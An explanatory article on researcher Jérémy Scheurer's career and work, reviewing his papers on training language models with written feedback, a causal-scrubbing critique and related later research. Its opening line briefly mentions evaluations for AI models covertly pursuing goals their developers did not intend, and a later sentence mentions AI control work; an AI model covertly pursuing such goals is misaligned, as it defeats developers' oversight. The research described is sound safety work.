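# Jérémy Scheurer: from language-feedback research at NYU to Apollo Research

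## Education, posts and collaborators

Jérémy Scheurer is a computer scientist at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for signs of covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He studied at ETH Zurich, then worked on training language models with written human feedback at New York University (NYU) and FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. He moved to Apollo in 2023.

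| Date | Post and work |
|---|---|
| 2020 | ETH Zurich: a paper on telling a skin lymphoma from eczema |
| April 2022 | NYU: first paper on training with written feedback |
| August 2022 | NYU and the Fund for Alignment Research (later FAR AI): UnpredicTable, a dataset made from web tables |
| March 2023 | NYU and FAR AI: two more papers on written feedback; also a forum post on causal scrubbing, a way of checking explanations of neural networks |
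| 2023 | Apollo Research: joins the starting team |
| November 2026 | Apollo Research: Member of Technical Staff, Science |

FAR AI's profile *Jérémy Scheurer* lists his degree as an MS in Computer Science but gives no year. Apollo Research lists his current title in *About Apollo*.

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and one that does this well can also write, summarise or program. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers also use comparison feedback, in which people mark the better of two outputs and the developers train the model towards the kind of output people prefer. Scheurer's work at NYU started from the criticism that such a mark carries little information, because it doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected text. Language feedback, a written comment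 on an output's faults and how to fix them, carries more. His later work concerns evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

### The ETH paper

Scheurer's 2020 paper from Zurich, *Semantic Segmentation of Histopathological Slides*, written with Ferrari and colleagues, tried to help pathologists tell mycosis fungoides from eczema, a problem unrelated to language. Mycosis fungoides is the most common T-cell lymphoma of the skin. It is rare, with an incidence of 4 in 100,000, and can be fatal, but patients who get the right treatment in time have an almost normal survival rate. In its early stages it closely resembles eczema, which is common and benign, both on the skin and under the microscope, and even experts struggle to tell them apart. The paper cites one study that found 48% agreement between pathologists and another in which specialists misclassified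 21.5% of cases.

Their software uses two networks in sequence. The first segments the slide, a scanned image of stained skin tissue, by assigning each pixel to one of three classes: epidermis (the outermost layer of skin), spongiosis (areas of the epidermis where fluid has built up between the cells) or everything else. Pathologists look for spongiosis, among other things, when they make the diagnosis. The second network uses the slide and the resulting map to classify the case as lymphoma or eczema. A doctor can also inspect the map to help judge whether to trust the classification.

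Pathologists and trained biologists at Kempf und Pfaltz, a Zurich laboratory, annotated 164 slides for the first step. Whole slides were too big for a standard graphics processor, so the team cut the training slides into 78,125 patches, deliberately sampling rarer kinds of tissue more heavily. The network was a U-Net, a common design for medical images, with its first half replaced by a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. It reached a mean intersection over union of 69%, against 58% for a plain U-Net. This measure is the overlap between prediction and annotation divided by the area that either one covers. The network also labelled 99% of pixels correctly, but this figure means little when one class dominates the image.

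The diagnosis went much less well. The team had 307 slides from 93 patients, and 209 of the slides showed eczema. This time they could not create more training examples by cutting slides into patches, because nobody knew which part of a slide decided the diagnosis. Their best model was right on 71% of slides. A program that always answered "eczema" would have been right on 68%, and the difference is no larger than the spread between the five rounds of testing. The model behaved much like that program, finding only 17% of the lymphoma slides. A second version, trained with a different loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), often mistook eczema for lymphoma. It found 88% of the lymphoma slides but was right on only 38% of all slides. Scheurer and colleagues thought both models might still be useful, one to filter out obvious eczema and the other to catch some cases in routine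 checks. But they wrote that pathologists could not yet rely on the classifier, and they wanted more data.

Scheurer, Claudio Ferrari and Luis Berenguer Todo Bom share first authorship of this paper as equal contributors, so no specific part of it can be credited to Scheurer.

### New York University and FAR AI

By April 2022 Scheurer was at NYU, his only affiliation in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) and in its November revision. The paper proposed having a model rewrite its own outputs in response to written comments, then finetuning a model on the rewrites. In August, *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (Chan, Pieler and colleagues, 2022) listed a second affiliation for him, the Fund for Alignment Research. Two papers from March 2023 list him under both NYU and FAR AI, the Fund's later name. *Training Language Models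 with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) deals with summaries, and *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) deals with computer programs.

The online biographies are less reliable. FAR AI calls him "currently a visiting researcher at New York University" who "used to work at FAR.AI with Ethan Perez". MATS, a programme in which established researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, has the same two sentences on its mentor page, *Jérémy Scheurer*, beneath a line that places him at Apollo. The NYU part is out of date on both pages, but the word "visiting" suggests that he had a guest's post there rather than a doctoral place or a regular job.

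In both the first feedback paper and the 2023 summarisation paper, Scheurer and Jun Shern Chan thank Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for the funding "that enabled this research". Perez held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. OpenAI provided access to its models and credits to run them.

### Two smaller works

UnpredicTable came from the same circle of researchers in the same months, but it uses no human feedback. It studies few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a handful of worked examples in its prompt. Earlier research had found that finetuning on many different tasks makes models better at this, and Chan and colleagues wanted to see what happens with a very large number of tasks. They made the tasks from tables on the web by choosing one column as the answer and having the model predict it from the others, so that each row became an example. One table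 on Google's support site, for instance, pairs things a user may want to do, such as reporting spam, with how to do them. After filtering out junk and tables that were too short, they had 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites.

They finetuned GPT-2, a small and already old language model, on various selections of these tasks and tested it on 52 others. Adding more tasks helped less than they had hoped, and beyond 5,000 tasks performance got worse. Oddly, finetuning only on tables from Google's support pages raised performance by 7.5% on average, compared with 6.7% for 40 datasets that researchers had curated for language tasks, even though none of the test tasks had anything to do with software. The team also sorted 2,000 tasks by hand into high, middling and low quality, and found a difference of less than 1% between the best and worst groups. They concluded that the model was getting better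 at few-shot learning in general, but said they could not tell why some data helps and other data doesn't. Chan is the first author and Scheurer the fourth of five.

The other small work, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023), is a forum post of 27 March 2023. (Three of the five authors signed with user names.) It examines a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for checking claims about how a neural network computes its answers. Suppose someone claims that a certain part of the network only registers whether a number is at least 3. If so, replacing that number, say a 5, with an 8 should do no harm. Causal scrubbing makes every swap that the claim allows and measures how much the network's average error changes. If the error rises, the claim is wrong.

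Scheurer and his co-authors tried this on small artificial computations they had built themselves, so they knew how each one worked. One computation added four digits in a fixed order. They wrote a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders, and the error after scrubbing tracked fairly well how wrong each hypothesis was. The method did badly in other cases. It cannot distinguish between two procedures that always give the same output, so a claim that a computation checks whether x₀ > x₁ passes even when the computation really compares 1/x₀ with 1/x₁. The team knew about this limit but found it easy to forget in practice.

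The failure they called cancellation is worse, because the method accepts a claim that also gets the outputs wrong. Suppose the inputs are two bits, with all four combinations equally common, and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A model that just returns the first bit is wrong half the time. If someone claims that it returns the second bit, scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, which fixes some of the model's errors and adds as many new ones. The average error stays at 0.5, so the false claim passes with a perfect score. Scheurer and colleagues advised looking at the error on each input separately and being careful with models that already do poorly on the task, since errors can cancel most in those models. They used only toy examples and made no claim about how often cancellation happens in real networks.

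The Long-Term Future Fund, another grant-maker in AI safety, funded the project. The post's acknowledgements include Marius Hobbhahn, now the chief executive of Apollo.

### The collaborators

Scheurer is first author of the 2022 feedback paper and the 2023 summarisation paper, and second author of the code paper. His co-authors are largely the same on all three.

| Collaborator | 2022 feedback paper | 2023 summarisation paper | 2023 code paper | Affiliations in 2023 |
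|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | author | author | author | NYU, FAR AI, Anthropic |
| Kyunghyun Cho | author | author | author | NYU, Genentech, CIFAR |
| Samuel Bowman | thanked | thanked | author | NYU |
| Jon Ander Campos | author | author | author | NYU, University of the Basque Country |
| Jun Shern Chan | author | author | author | NYU, FAR AI |
| Angelica Chen | author | author | first author | NYU |
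| Tomasz Korbak | – | author | author | NYU, FAR AI, University of Sussex |

Perez is Scheurer's closest collaborator. He is the last author on all three papers, also co-wrote UnpredicTable, and is the only colleague named in FAR AI's biography of Scheurer. According to FAR AI's profile *Ethan Perez*, he did his doctorate at NYU with Cho as one of his two advisers. That probably explains how Cho, a professor of computer science and data science, joined the project.

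Bowman's connection to Scheurer is looser. He led NYU's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024 and belonged to the ML² laboratory. The programming study's code and data are in a repository under the laboratory's name. But of the three papers, Bowman co-wrote only that study, and its first author is Chen, not Scheurer. The other two list him among the people who gave advice. This is weak evidence that Scheurer was a member of Bowman's group.

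Chan and Scheurer had the same funder and co-wrote four papers. Campos, then a doctoral student on a Spanish government grant, was second author on both summarisation papers. Korbak joined in 2023. He had earlier argued, with Perez and another co-author, that a standard way of training models on human preferences amounts to a form of Bayesian inference. In the 2023 summarisation paper, he and his co-authors made the same kind of argument for written feedback.

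Several of the group have since moved to AI companies. Perez is at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where he leads a team working on AI control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are untrustworthy) and robustness to attack, according to MATS's *Ethan Perez*. Bowman works on technical safety at the same company and is on long-term leave from NYU. Cho writes in *Kyunghyun Cho* that he is based at NYU, where he directs the Global Frontier AI Lab with Yann LeCun. He left the biotechnology company Genentech in January 2026.

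Korbak went to OpenAI, as did Mikita Balesni, who had led the first evaluation work at Apollo Research with Scheurer in 2023. OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, as Tech Times UK reported on 2 October 2026 in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News also reports that the three accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, and that Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI itself had brought in.

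## Teaching a model to summarise from written feedback

Scheurer and colleagues based their 2022 paper on the argument that a written comment gives developers more information than a choice between two outputs, which conveys at most one bit. The team later added a safety argument in a forum post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*. If a judge approves of an attempt in which a model ran to the right and reached its goal, the model might learn from the approval alone either to reach the goal or to run to the right. A comment could clarify which the judge meant.

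Ordinary training can't use written comments directly. Finetuning needs examples of good outputs, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, needs a score. But if a model rewrites its output using the comments, the rewrite can serve as an example for finetuning.

They worked with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire these models on 4 January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments on them.

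### One post, step by step

The posts came from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In one, a woman suspects that her boyfriend once visited an old flame and lied about it. The team first had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions, summarise the post. Its summary was a single question, asking whether she should ask her "committed boyfriend" if he lied about the visit.

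One of the researchers then wrote a comment asking to remove the word "committed", which the post doesn't stress, and to add several missing facts. These were that the suspected visit took place about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend had denied it when the woman asked him while they were both drunk, that he had lied to her before, and that she was unsure whether to bring it up again.

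Next, the team gave InstructGPT the post, the first summary and the comment, and instructed it to write an improved summary. They sampled 20 of these refinements and kept the one whose text embedding was closest to the comment's. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This method makes sense if the comment spells out what a good summary should contain, as this one does. The chosen refinement mentions that the visit would have been early in the relationship, that the boyfriend denied it and that he has lied before, and it drops the word "committed". When InstructGPT rewrote the summary without the comment, it kept "committed" and added only that the woman was torn.

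The team did this for 100 posts and finetuned GPT-3 on the 100 pairs of post and chosen refinement. (OpenAI did not offer finetuning for InstructGPT.) The pairs don't include the comments, so the finetuned model learns to write, from the post alone, the kind of summary that previously took a comment and a rewrite.

The method works only if the model can follow written feedback, which the team tested separately. They generated sentences containing up to ten insults, asked various models to delete one to three specific ones and leave the rest, and counted only exact matches with the right answer. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), got 38.5% right, while every smaller model scored under 9%. The team concluded that only the largest models could use feedback. Even those failed on most sentences, although requiring an exact match is strict, and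 deleting words is very different from improving a summary. The test was mainly useful for deciding which model to use.

### The result from 100 comments

Scheurer and colleagues tested the finetuned model on 100 new posts. Its win rate against the Reddit users' own summaries, with ties counted as half a win, was 51.0 ± 5.0%. The researchers described this as roughly human-level summarisation from only 100 samples of feedback. The ± figure is a standard error, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 41% and 61%.

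Reddit users' summaries are a fairly easy benchmark, and other researchers had already beaten it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained models on comparison feedback with posts from the same collection. Human judges preferred the results to the users' summaries, 61% of the time according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). Scheurer's paper was new in how little feedback it used. Stiennon and colleagues had trained a published reward model, which scores outputs as human judges would, on about 64,000 comparisons. But comparing these amounts isn't fair, because InstructGPT wrote the refinements and OpenAI had already trained it extensively.

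The comments also account for only a small part of the improvement. Plain GPT-3 had a win rate of 19.0%. Finetuning it on InstructGPT's first summaries, which no one had commented on or improved, raised this to 44.0%. Imitating InstructGPT therefore accounted for 25 of the 32 percentage points gained. In a direct comparison, the model trained on refinements beat the one trained on first summaries 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time, which suggests that the refinements helped, but the difference could be due to chance.

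Two of the authors wrote the comments, and one author judged the main comparison. The team called the findings initial and said they planned larger evaluations to confirm them.

The evidence that the refinements used the comments was stronger. The refinements included at least one of the commenter's points 72.0% of the time, compared with 15.0% for rewrites made without the comment.

### The 2023 algorithm and its derivation

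In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and made it repeatable, so that after finetuning, people can comment on the new model's outputs and the process starts again. They now sampled five refinements per post and changed how they chose among them. They asked the instruction-tuned model itself whether each new summary incorporated the comment, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because models are sensitive to wording, they averaged the score over five versions of the question.

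The paper also derives the method mathematically. Call the quality of a summary R(x). The team defined a target distribution in which each possible summary x of a post has the probability

p*(x) ∝ exp(βR(x)).

The number β sets how strongly the target distribution favours good summaries. At β = 0 all summaries are equally likely, and as β grows the best ones take a larger share of the probability. Training should bring the model's distribution as close to the target as possible, which amounts to finetuning the model on summaries drawn from the target.

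Nobody can draw summaries directly from the target distribution, so the team used importance sampling, drawing them from another distribution q and weighting each one by p*(x)/q(x). The weights correct for summaries that q produces too often or too rarely. This works best when q is close to the target, so the team used the feedback procedure as q, in which a model writes a summary, a person comments on it and a model refines it.

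Computing the weights requires q(x), the probability that the whole procedure ends in exactly the summary x. Finding it would mean summing over every first summary the model might have written and every comment a person might have made on it. Scheurer and colleagues assumed that q(x) is constant, so the weights depend only on exp(βR(x)). (*Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal version by Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), uses the wording "relatively constant".) Two refinements with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, get 57% and 43% of the weight at β = 1, and 95% and 5% at β = 10. The team let β go to infinity, which gives the best refinement all the weight and reduces the method to ordinary finetuning on the top-scoring refinement for each post.

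The assumption removes the correction that importance sampling is meant to make. If the refining model overuses a stock phrase, refinements with that phrase will turn up too often, and the weights will no longer correct for it. An infinite β doesn't help, since the selected refinement still comes from the same five candidates. The team's justification is also odd. They wrote that human feedback is good enough to make all the samples equally good, but q(x) measures how likely a summary is, not how good it is. And if the refinements were equally good, there would be no reason to pick the best one. The derivation makes it plausible that finetuning on good refinements is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model ends up near the target.

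Scheurer and colleagues saw an advantage over reinforcement learning in ILF, because it aims for a varied set of good outputs while reinforcement learning only maximises reward. This is true for moderate values of β. When β is infinite, the target contains only the best summary of each post, and most of the advantage disappears. An appendix gives a Bayesian version of the derivation, which treats the feedback as evidence for updating the model. It follows the approach of Korbak, Perez and Buckley in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

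### Five thousand comments

The new study was much larger. The team hired 31 annotators through the company Surge AI to work on 5,000 training posts. For each post, an annotator chose the better of two summaries, wrote a comment on a third and then wrote an ideal summary. The annotation and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. Judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. The win rates below look much worse than those of 2022 because they are measured against the annotators' summaries.

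For the comparison-feedback baseline, the team trained a reward model on the annotators' choices. They then had the instruction-tuned model write 64 summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest. They used this method, called best-of-N sampling, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, which they did not test. They tried all the methods on 698 new posts in two rounds of judging, and the second round included a combination of ILF with best-of-64.

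| Method, with 5,000 training posts | Win rate, first round | Win rate, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| Finetuning on first summaries | 27.3% | – |
| Finetuning on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best-of-64 with comparison feedback | above ILF | 45.1% |
| ILF and best-of-64 combined | – | 50.8% |

The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points. ILF clearly beat the untrained baseline. Its lead over finetuning on human summaries, which the paper presents as a surprising success, is much less certain. It was 2.4 points in the first round, with an error of 1.7 on each figure, and 0.6 points in the second. The judges saw the same ILF summaries both times, yet the win rate rose from 31.3% to 36.0%, a bigger change than the lead in either round. The team attributed such shifts to the different set of competing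 methods and to noise in human judgment.

Even a draw would be interesting, because the human summaries were better than the refinements and would be expected to produce a better model. The team also tuned the training settings on the human summaries, which if anything favoured that method. They explain the result by suggesting that refinements are easier for a model to imitate, since the refinements were more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries were. However, finetuning on refinements moved the model further from its starting point than finetuning on human summaries did, which fits this explanation less well and is the opposite of what the team had expected.

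Comparison feedback outperformed ILF, 45.1% to 36.0%. It takes more computation to run, since the model has to write 64 summaries for each one a user sees and the reward model has to score them all, but the feedback was faster to collect. On average an annotator needed 62 seconds for a comparison, 183 for a comment and 196 for an ideal summary. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 250. A comment may well contain more information than a comparison, but it takes about three times as long, almost as long as writing an ideal summary.

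The combined method gave the study's best result, 50.8 ± 1.9%. Judges with no stake in the outcome rated its summaries level with those of careful human writers, which makes the result far more convincing than the 51.0% of 2022. Scheurer and colleagues took it as a sign that comments and comparisons teach a model different things. They may be right, but they didn't try best-of-64 on a model finetuned on human summaries, so it's hard to say whether the comments made the difference or whether any decent finetuning would have done the same.

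### What the comments contributed

The finding from 100 comments did not hold when crowd workers wrote the 100 comments. ILF then had a win rate of 19.6%, the same as finetuning on the first summaries and lower than the 22.5% of the model with no further training. In 2022, both kinds of finetuning had beaten that model.

The earlier method of choosing refinements, which picked the one closest to the comment by embedding, also failed. Its choices beat randomly picked refinements 48.3 ± 3.0% of the time, no better than chance. The team attributed this to how the comments were written. In 2022 the authors had written their own and made a point of saying how to improve the summary, so a good refinement would resemble the comment. This time, annotators were told to name the single most important shortcoming in whatever form they liked. A comment such as "this leaves out the main problem" doesn't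 resemble a summary that fixes the omission. The team also listed other possible causes, including different prompts, training settings and judges, but did not test them one by one.

Scheurer and colleagues' new method for selecting refinements beat random choice 56.0 ± 3.0% of the time, but simply choosing the longest refinement did so 65.0% of the time. They reasonably treated the length rule as specific to this task, but it also shows that the judges tended to prefer longer summaries within the 48-token limit (tokens are words or pieces of words). About 77% of the comments concerned missing content, so a model that follows them will usually write more. Some of the apparent learning from feedback may therefore just be learning to write longer summaries.

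The most direct test of the comments involved no finetuning and compared the rewritten summaries with the first ones. When the team asked the model to improve a summary without giving it a comment, judges preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a comment, and to 69.1% when the team also used the comment to select one of five refinements. Asking for an improvement therefore helped more than adding a comment did, although some of the gain from selection is also due to the comment. The comments did affect what the model wrote, since the selected refinements addressed the commenter's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for rewrites without a comment.

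The team never finetuned a model on those rewrites made without comments. This is the most important gap in the study, because such a model would have needed no human comments and might have performed nearly as well as ILF.

The team tried repeating the loop on a small scale, with 100 new comments per round. A model that went through two rounds beat one given the same amount of further training on first-round refinements, by 53.2% to 46.8%. Repeating the loop gave little or no advantage over finetuning GPT-3 in one go on equally many first-round refinements, with win rates of 49.4% after two rounds and 50.9% after three. Finetuning the original GPT-3 on the refinements from all three rounds together worked better, at 55.6%, but the same approach with two rounds gave 48.9%. The team suspected that a model finetuned in stages forgets what it learned earlier, but had no explanation for the 48.9%.

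The researchers wrote in *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* that they had not shown ILF to need less data than other methods, though they thought it might with larger models and more feedback. (A different method, in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), later matched a standard form of reinforcement learning on summaries with 20% of the samples.) They also said that ILF could not simply replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a trained reward model can score any number of new outputs, while ILF needs a person to comment on every output it improves. They were optimistic that a language model could write the comments instead, but did not yet know whether those comments would be good enough.

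## Written feedback for computer code, and what became of the idea

Programs are easier to judge than summaries because a developer can run them. In 2023, Angelica Chen led a study that tried ILF on code, with Scheurer as second author. The 2024 journal version combines that work with the large study on summaries and names Chen and Scheurer as equal contributors.

For code, unit tests replace the language model that judged the quality of refinements in the summarisation study. A unit test runs a function on a given input and checks the result. A program scores 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The tests also show which programs need written feedback.

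The team worked with CodeGen, an openly available model with 6.1 billion parameters. Given a faulty program, a comment and one worked example, CodeGen produced a repair that passed the tests 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the comment belonged to a different program. It was therefore using the comments, but it seldom succeeded, so the team trained a separate copy to make repairs.

### From faulty code to repaired code

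One of the paper's examples asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The faulty version does this:

```python
lst.sort()
return sum(lst[:3])
```

It sorts the list and adds the first three numbers. For the sample list in the task description, [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7], it returns 7 + 10 + 20 = 37, which is correct. But for a list such as [-5, 0, 1, 2, 3] it would return -4 instead of 6. The comment points out that the code adds the smallest three numbers, not the smallest three positive ones, and that it needs to disregard negatives and 0. The repair adds one line at the start, which keeps only the numbers above 0:

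```python
lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

As with the summaries, the final model trains without the comments.

### The experiment

The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems, a benchmark of 974 exercises for beginners with three unit tests each. CodeGen made 30 attempts at every task and solved none of them correctly for 321 tasks. For these tasks, annotators from Surge AI looked at up to ten failed programs and chose one that seemed easy to fix. They wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it, then repaired the program with as few edits as possible. The team threw out wrong comments, repairs that failed the tests and repairs that changed too much of the program. That left 195 triples of faulty program, comment and human repair, which cost an average of $23 and took 27 minutes each.

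Chen and colleagues trained the repair model on 44 triples, then gave it the faulty programs and comments from 128 other tasks. A single repair now passed the tests 19% of the time, and in 30 attempts per task the model produced at least one working repair for 78 tasks. The team randomly picked one working repair for each of these 78 tasks and finetuned a fresh copy of CodeGen on them. Repairs failed more often when a comment covered several bugs, and the team suggested giving the model one correction at a time.

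They tested the result on 100 further tasks, again with 30 attempts each. Their main measure was pass@1, the estimated chance that a single program passes all its tests. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten programs does. If c of the 30 programs pass, the estimate for k tries is

pass@k = 1 − C(30 − c, k) / C(30, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one try this is just c/30. A task with 6 working programs out of 30 has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 93%.

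| What CodeGen was finetuned on | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF: model repairs based on human comments | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

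ILF raised pass@1 from 26% to 36%, which the paper reports as a 38% relative gain. The abstract of the journal version gives a larger improvement, from 22% to 36%, because it starts from the model finetuned on the benchmark's solutions, which performed worse than the original model.

Surprisingly, correct solutions made the model worse. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one for the summaries, which is that more of these solutions than of either kind of repair were highly unpredictable to CodeGen. The repairs start from code that CodeGen wrote, so they stay close to its style.

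The paper gives no error margins for these figures. With 100 test tasks, the standard error of a pass rate could be as high as about 5 points, although testing every method on the same tasks cancels some of this error when the methods are compared. The choice of tasks also matters, since the original model scored 26% on these tasks and 31% on the whole benchmark. The 10-point gain is probably real. The 3-point lead over human repairs could easily be chance, and there was no lead at pass@10. The team tuned the training settings for the other methods but not for ILF, so the comparison did not favour ILF.

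### How much feedback it took

Chen and colleagues described ILF as needing very little feedback, only 122 pieces in total, of which 44 were used to train the repair model and 78 led to successful repairs. But nobody could know beforehand which repairs would succeed, so ILF needed comments on all 128 tasks. The total is therefore nearer 172 (44 + 128), a sum the authors do not give. This excludes the comments they discarded.

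The number is still small, but the claim that ILF needs less data than training on human-written programs is weaker. ILF reached 36% with about 172 comments and 44 human repairs, while the model trained on human repairs reached 33% with 78 repairs and no comments. The annotators had repaired the programs for all 128 tasks, but the team trained on only 78 of these repairs so that every method would learn from the same tasks. With all 128, the model trained on human repairs might have matched ILF.

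ILF could still save work if writing a comment takes much less time than writing a repair. The team assumed that it often does, but the 27 minutes cover both tasks, so the study doesn't show whether this is true. Chen and colleagues make a better argument in the journal version, where they replaced the trained repair model with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which needed only two worked examples in the prompt. Finetuning CodeGen on the resulting repairs gave a pass@1 of 34% with GPT-3.5 and 32% with GPT-4, so a capable model makes most of the 44 training repairs unnecessary.

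### Comments written by a model

The two InstructGPT rows in the table come from a test of whether a model could replace the human commenters. Neither version beat the original CodeGen on pass@1. Having InstructGPT comment on up to 200 tasks helped a little, but the results stayed below those with human comments.

Chen and colleagues read 50 comments from each source to find out why. The human comments dealt with 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's with 1.1. InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of the programs, although all of them were faulty, and sometimes wrote only "Great job!" Another 8% of its comments were irrelevant, while none of the human ones were.

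This is good evidence that InstructGPT wrote worse comments, but weaker evidence that the comments caused the lower pass rates, because InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in that test. Its repairs were often correct even when its comment was wrong, so it can't have depended much on the comments. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results show that human comments also work with other repair models, but the team did not test either model with its own comments or with none.

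The authors expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved. By then, Anthropic had trained an assistant on a large amount of model-written criticism.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to make an assistant harmless without human labels for harmful answers. They gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using one of 16 written principles, and to revise it. In the wifi example, the model criticised the hacking as an invasion of privacy and revised its answer to advise against it. The researchers repeated this process up to four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then finetuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

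Scheurer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Bai and colleagues had trained their assistant "using ILF" on feedback written by a language model. This is a fair description of the steps, since both methods involve criticizing an output, revising it, and finetuning on revisions. But Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every round instead of selecting the best one, and they followed this stage with reinforcement learning.

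Bai and colleagues cite Scheurer's work in a footnote in *Constitutional AI* about training models to imitate the explanations people give when they judge AI behaviour, an idea they left for later. Perez and Bowman co-wrote the paper, so the two groups knew of each other's research. But Bai and colleagues don't credit Scheurer with their method in the footnote, and it would go too far to say that Constitutional AI came out of his work.

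In a comparison relevant to ILF, Bai and colleagues also asked models to revise their answers without criticising them first. Criticism helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This resembles the results for InstructGPT's repairs, and for the summaries, where simply asking for a better version brought much of the improvement.

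The finetuned assistant was less harmful than the helpful model it started from, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. Reinforcement learning on an AI's choices between pairs of answers then made it less harmful than the model trained on human judgments. Model feedback had thus outperformed human feedback in one area, harmlessness, before the code paper appeared. But that feedback consisted of comparisons, and the model giving it had a set of written principles to apply.

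### Research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since combined written criticism with reinforcement learning. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on criticism from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. (This Chen is Lili Chen, of Carnegie Mellon University.) Llama answers a question, Qwen criticises the answer, and Llama tries again. As in ILF, the aim is a model that does well on its first try, without feedback.

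In their first method, self-distillation, Llama learns to give its second answer straight away. The method weights each second answer by its score minus the average score of the first answers. If the first answers average 0.2, a correct second answer gets a weight of +0.8 and a wrong one gets −0.2, so Llama learns to avoid the wrong one. In the second method, feedback modelling, Llama also learns to predict Qwen's criticism.

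| Test | Llama before training | Reinforcement learning on scores alone | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10 by a model) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. When Song and colleagues replaced Qwen's criticism with just a sentence marking the answer correct or incorrect, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the criticism mattered.

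Song and colleagues cite Scheurer's 2023 work as an example of finetuning only on the second answers that succeed. They tried this approach on the puzzles and in mathematics, and it did worse than self-distillation. They attribute this to the model learning nothing from failed answers. The result points to a weakness in ILF, since the code study discarded every failed repair, but Song's team did not test ILF as Scheurer's team had used it, with human comments collected in a few rounds.

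Two other papers, *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) and *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cite the 2024 journal version. The citations show that researchers still know the work, but not whether they built on it.

Another line of research keeps the comment in the training data, whereas ILF removes it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a model that learns to produce responses that match a given piece of feedback, so nobody has to turn the feedback into a score. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that models trained on full criticisms may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. When ILF is used for code, unit tests will usually catch a bad repair that results from a bad comment, but there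 is no such check for summaries or conversations.

These results fit the expectation that model feedback would improve. In 2023, training on InstructGPT's comments and repairs did not improve CodeGen's first attempts, whereas Llama scored more than twice as high on the logic puzzles with Qwen's criticism as with ordinary reinforcement learning. But Song and colleagues had no human critics to compare with Qwen, so they did not measure the gap between human and model feedback that Chen and Scheurer's team had in mind.

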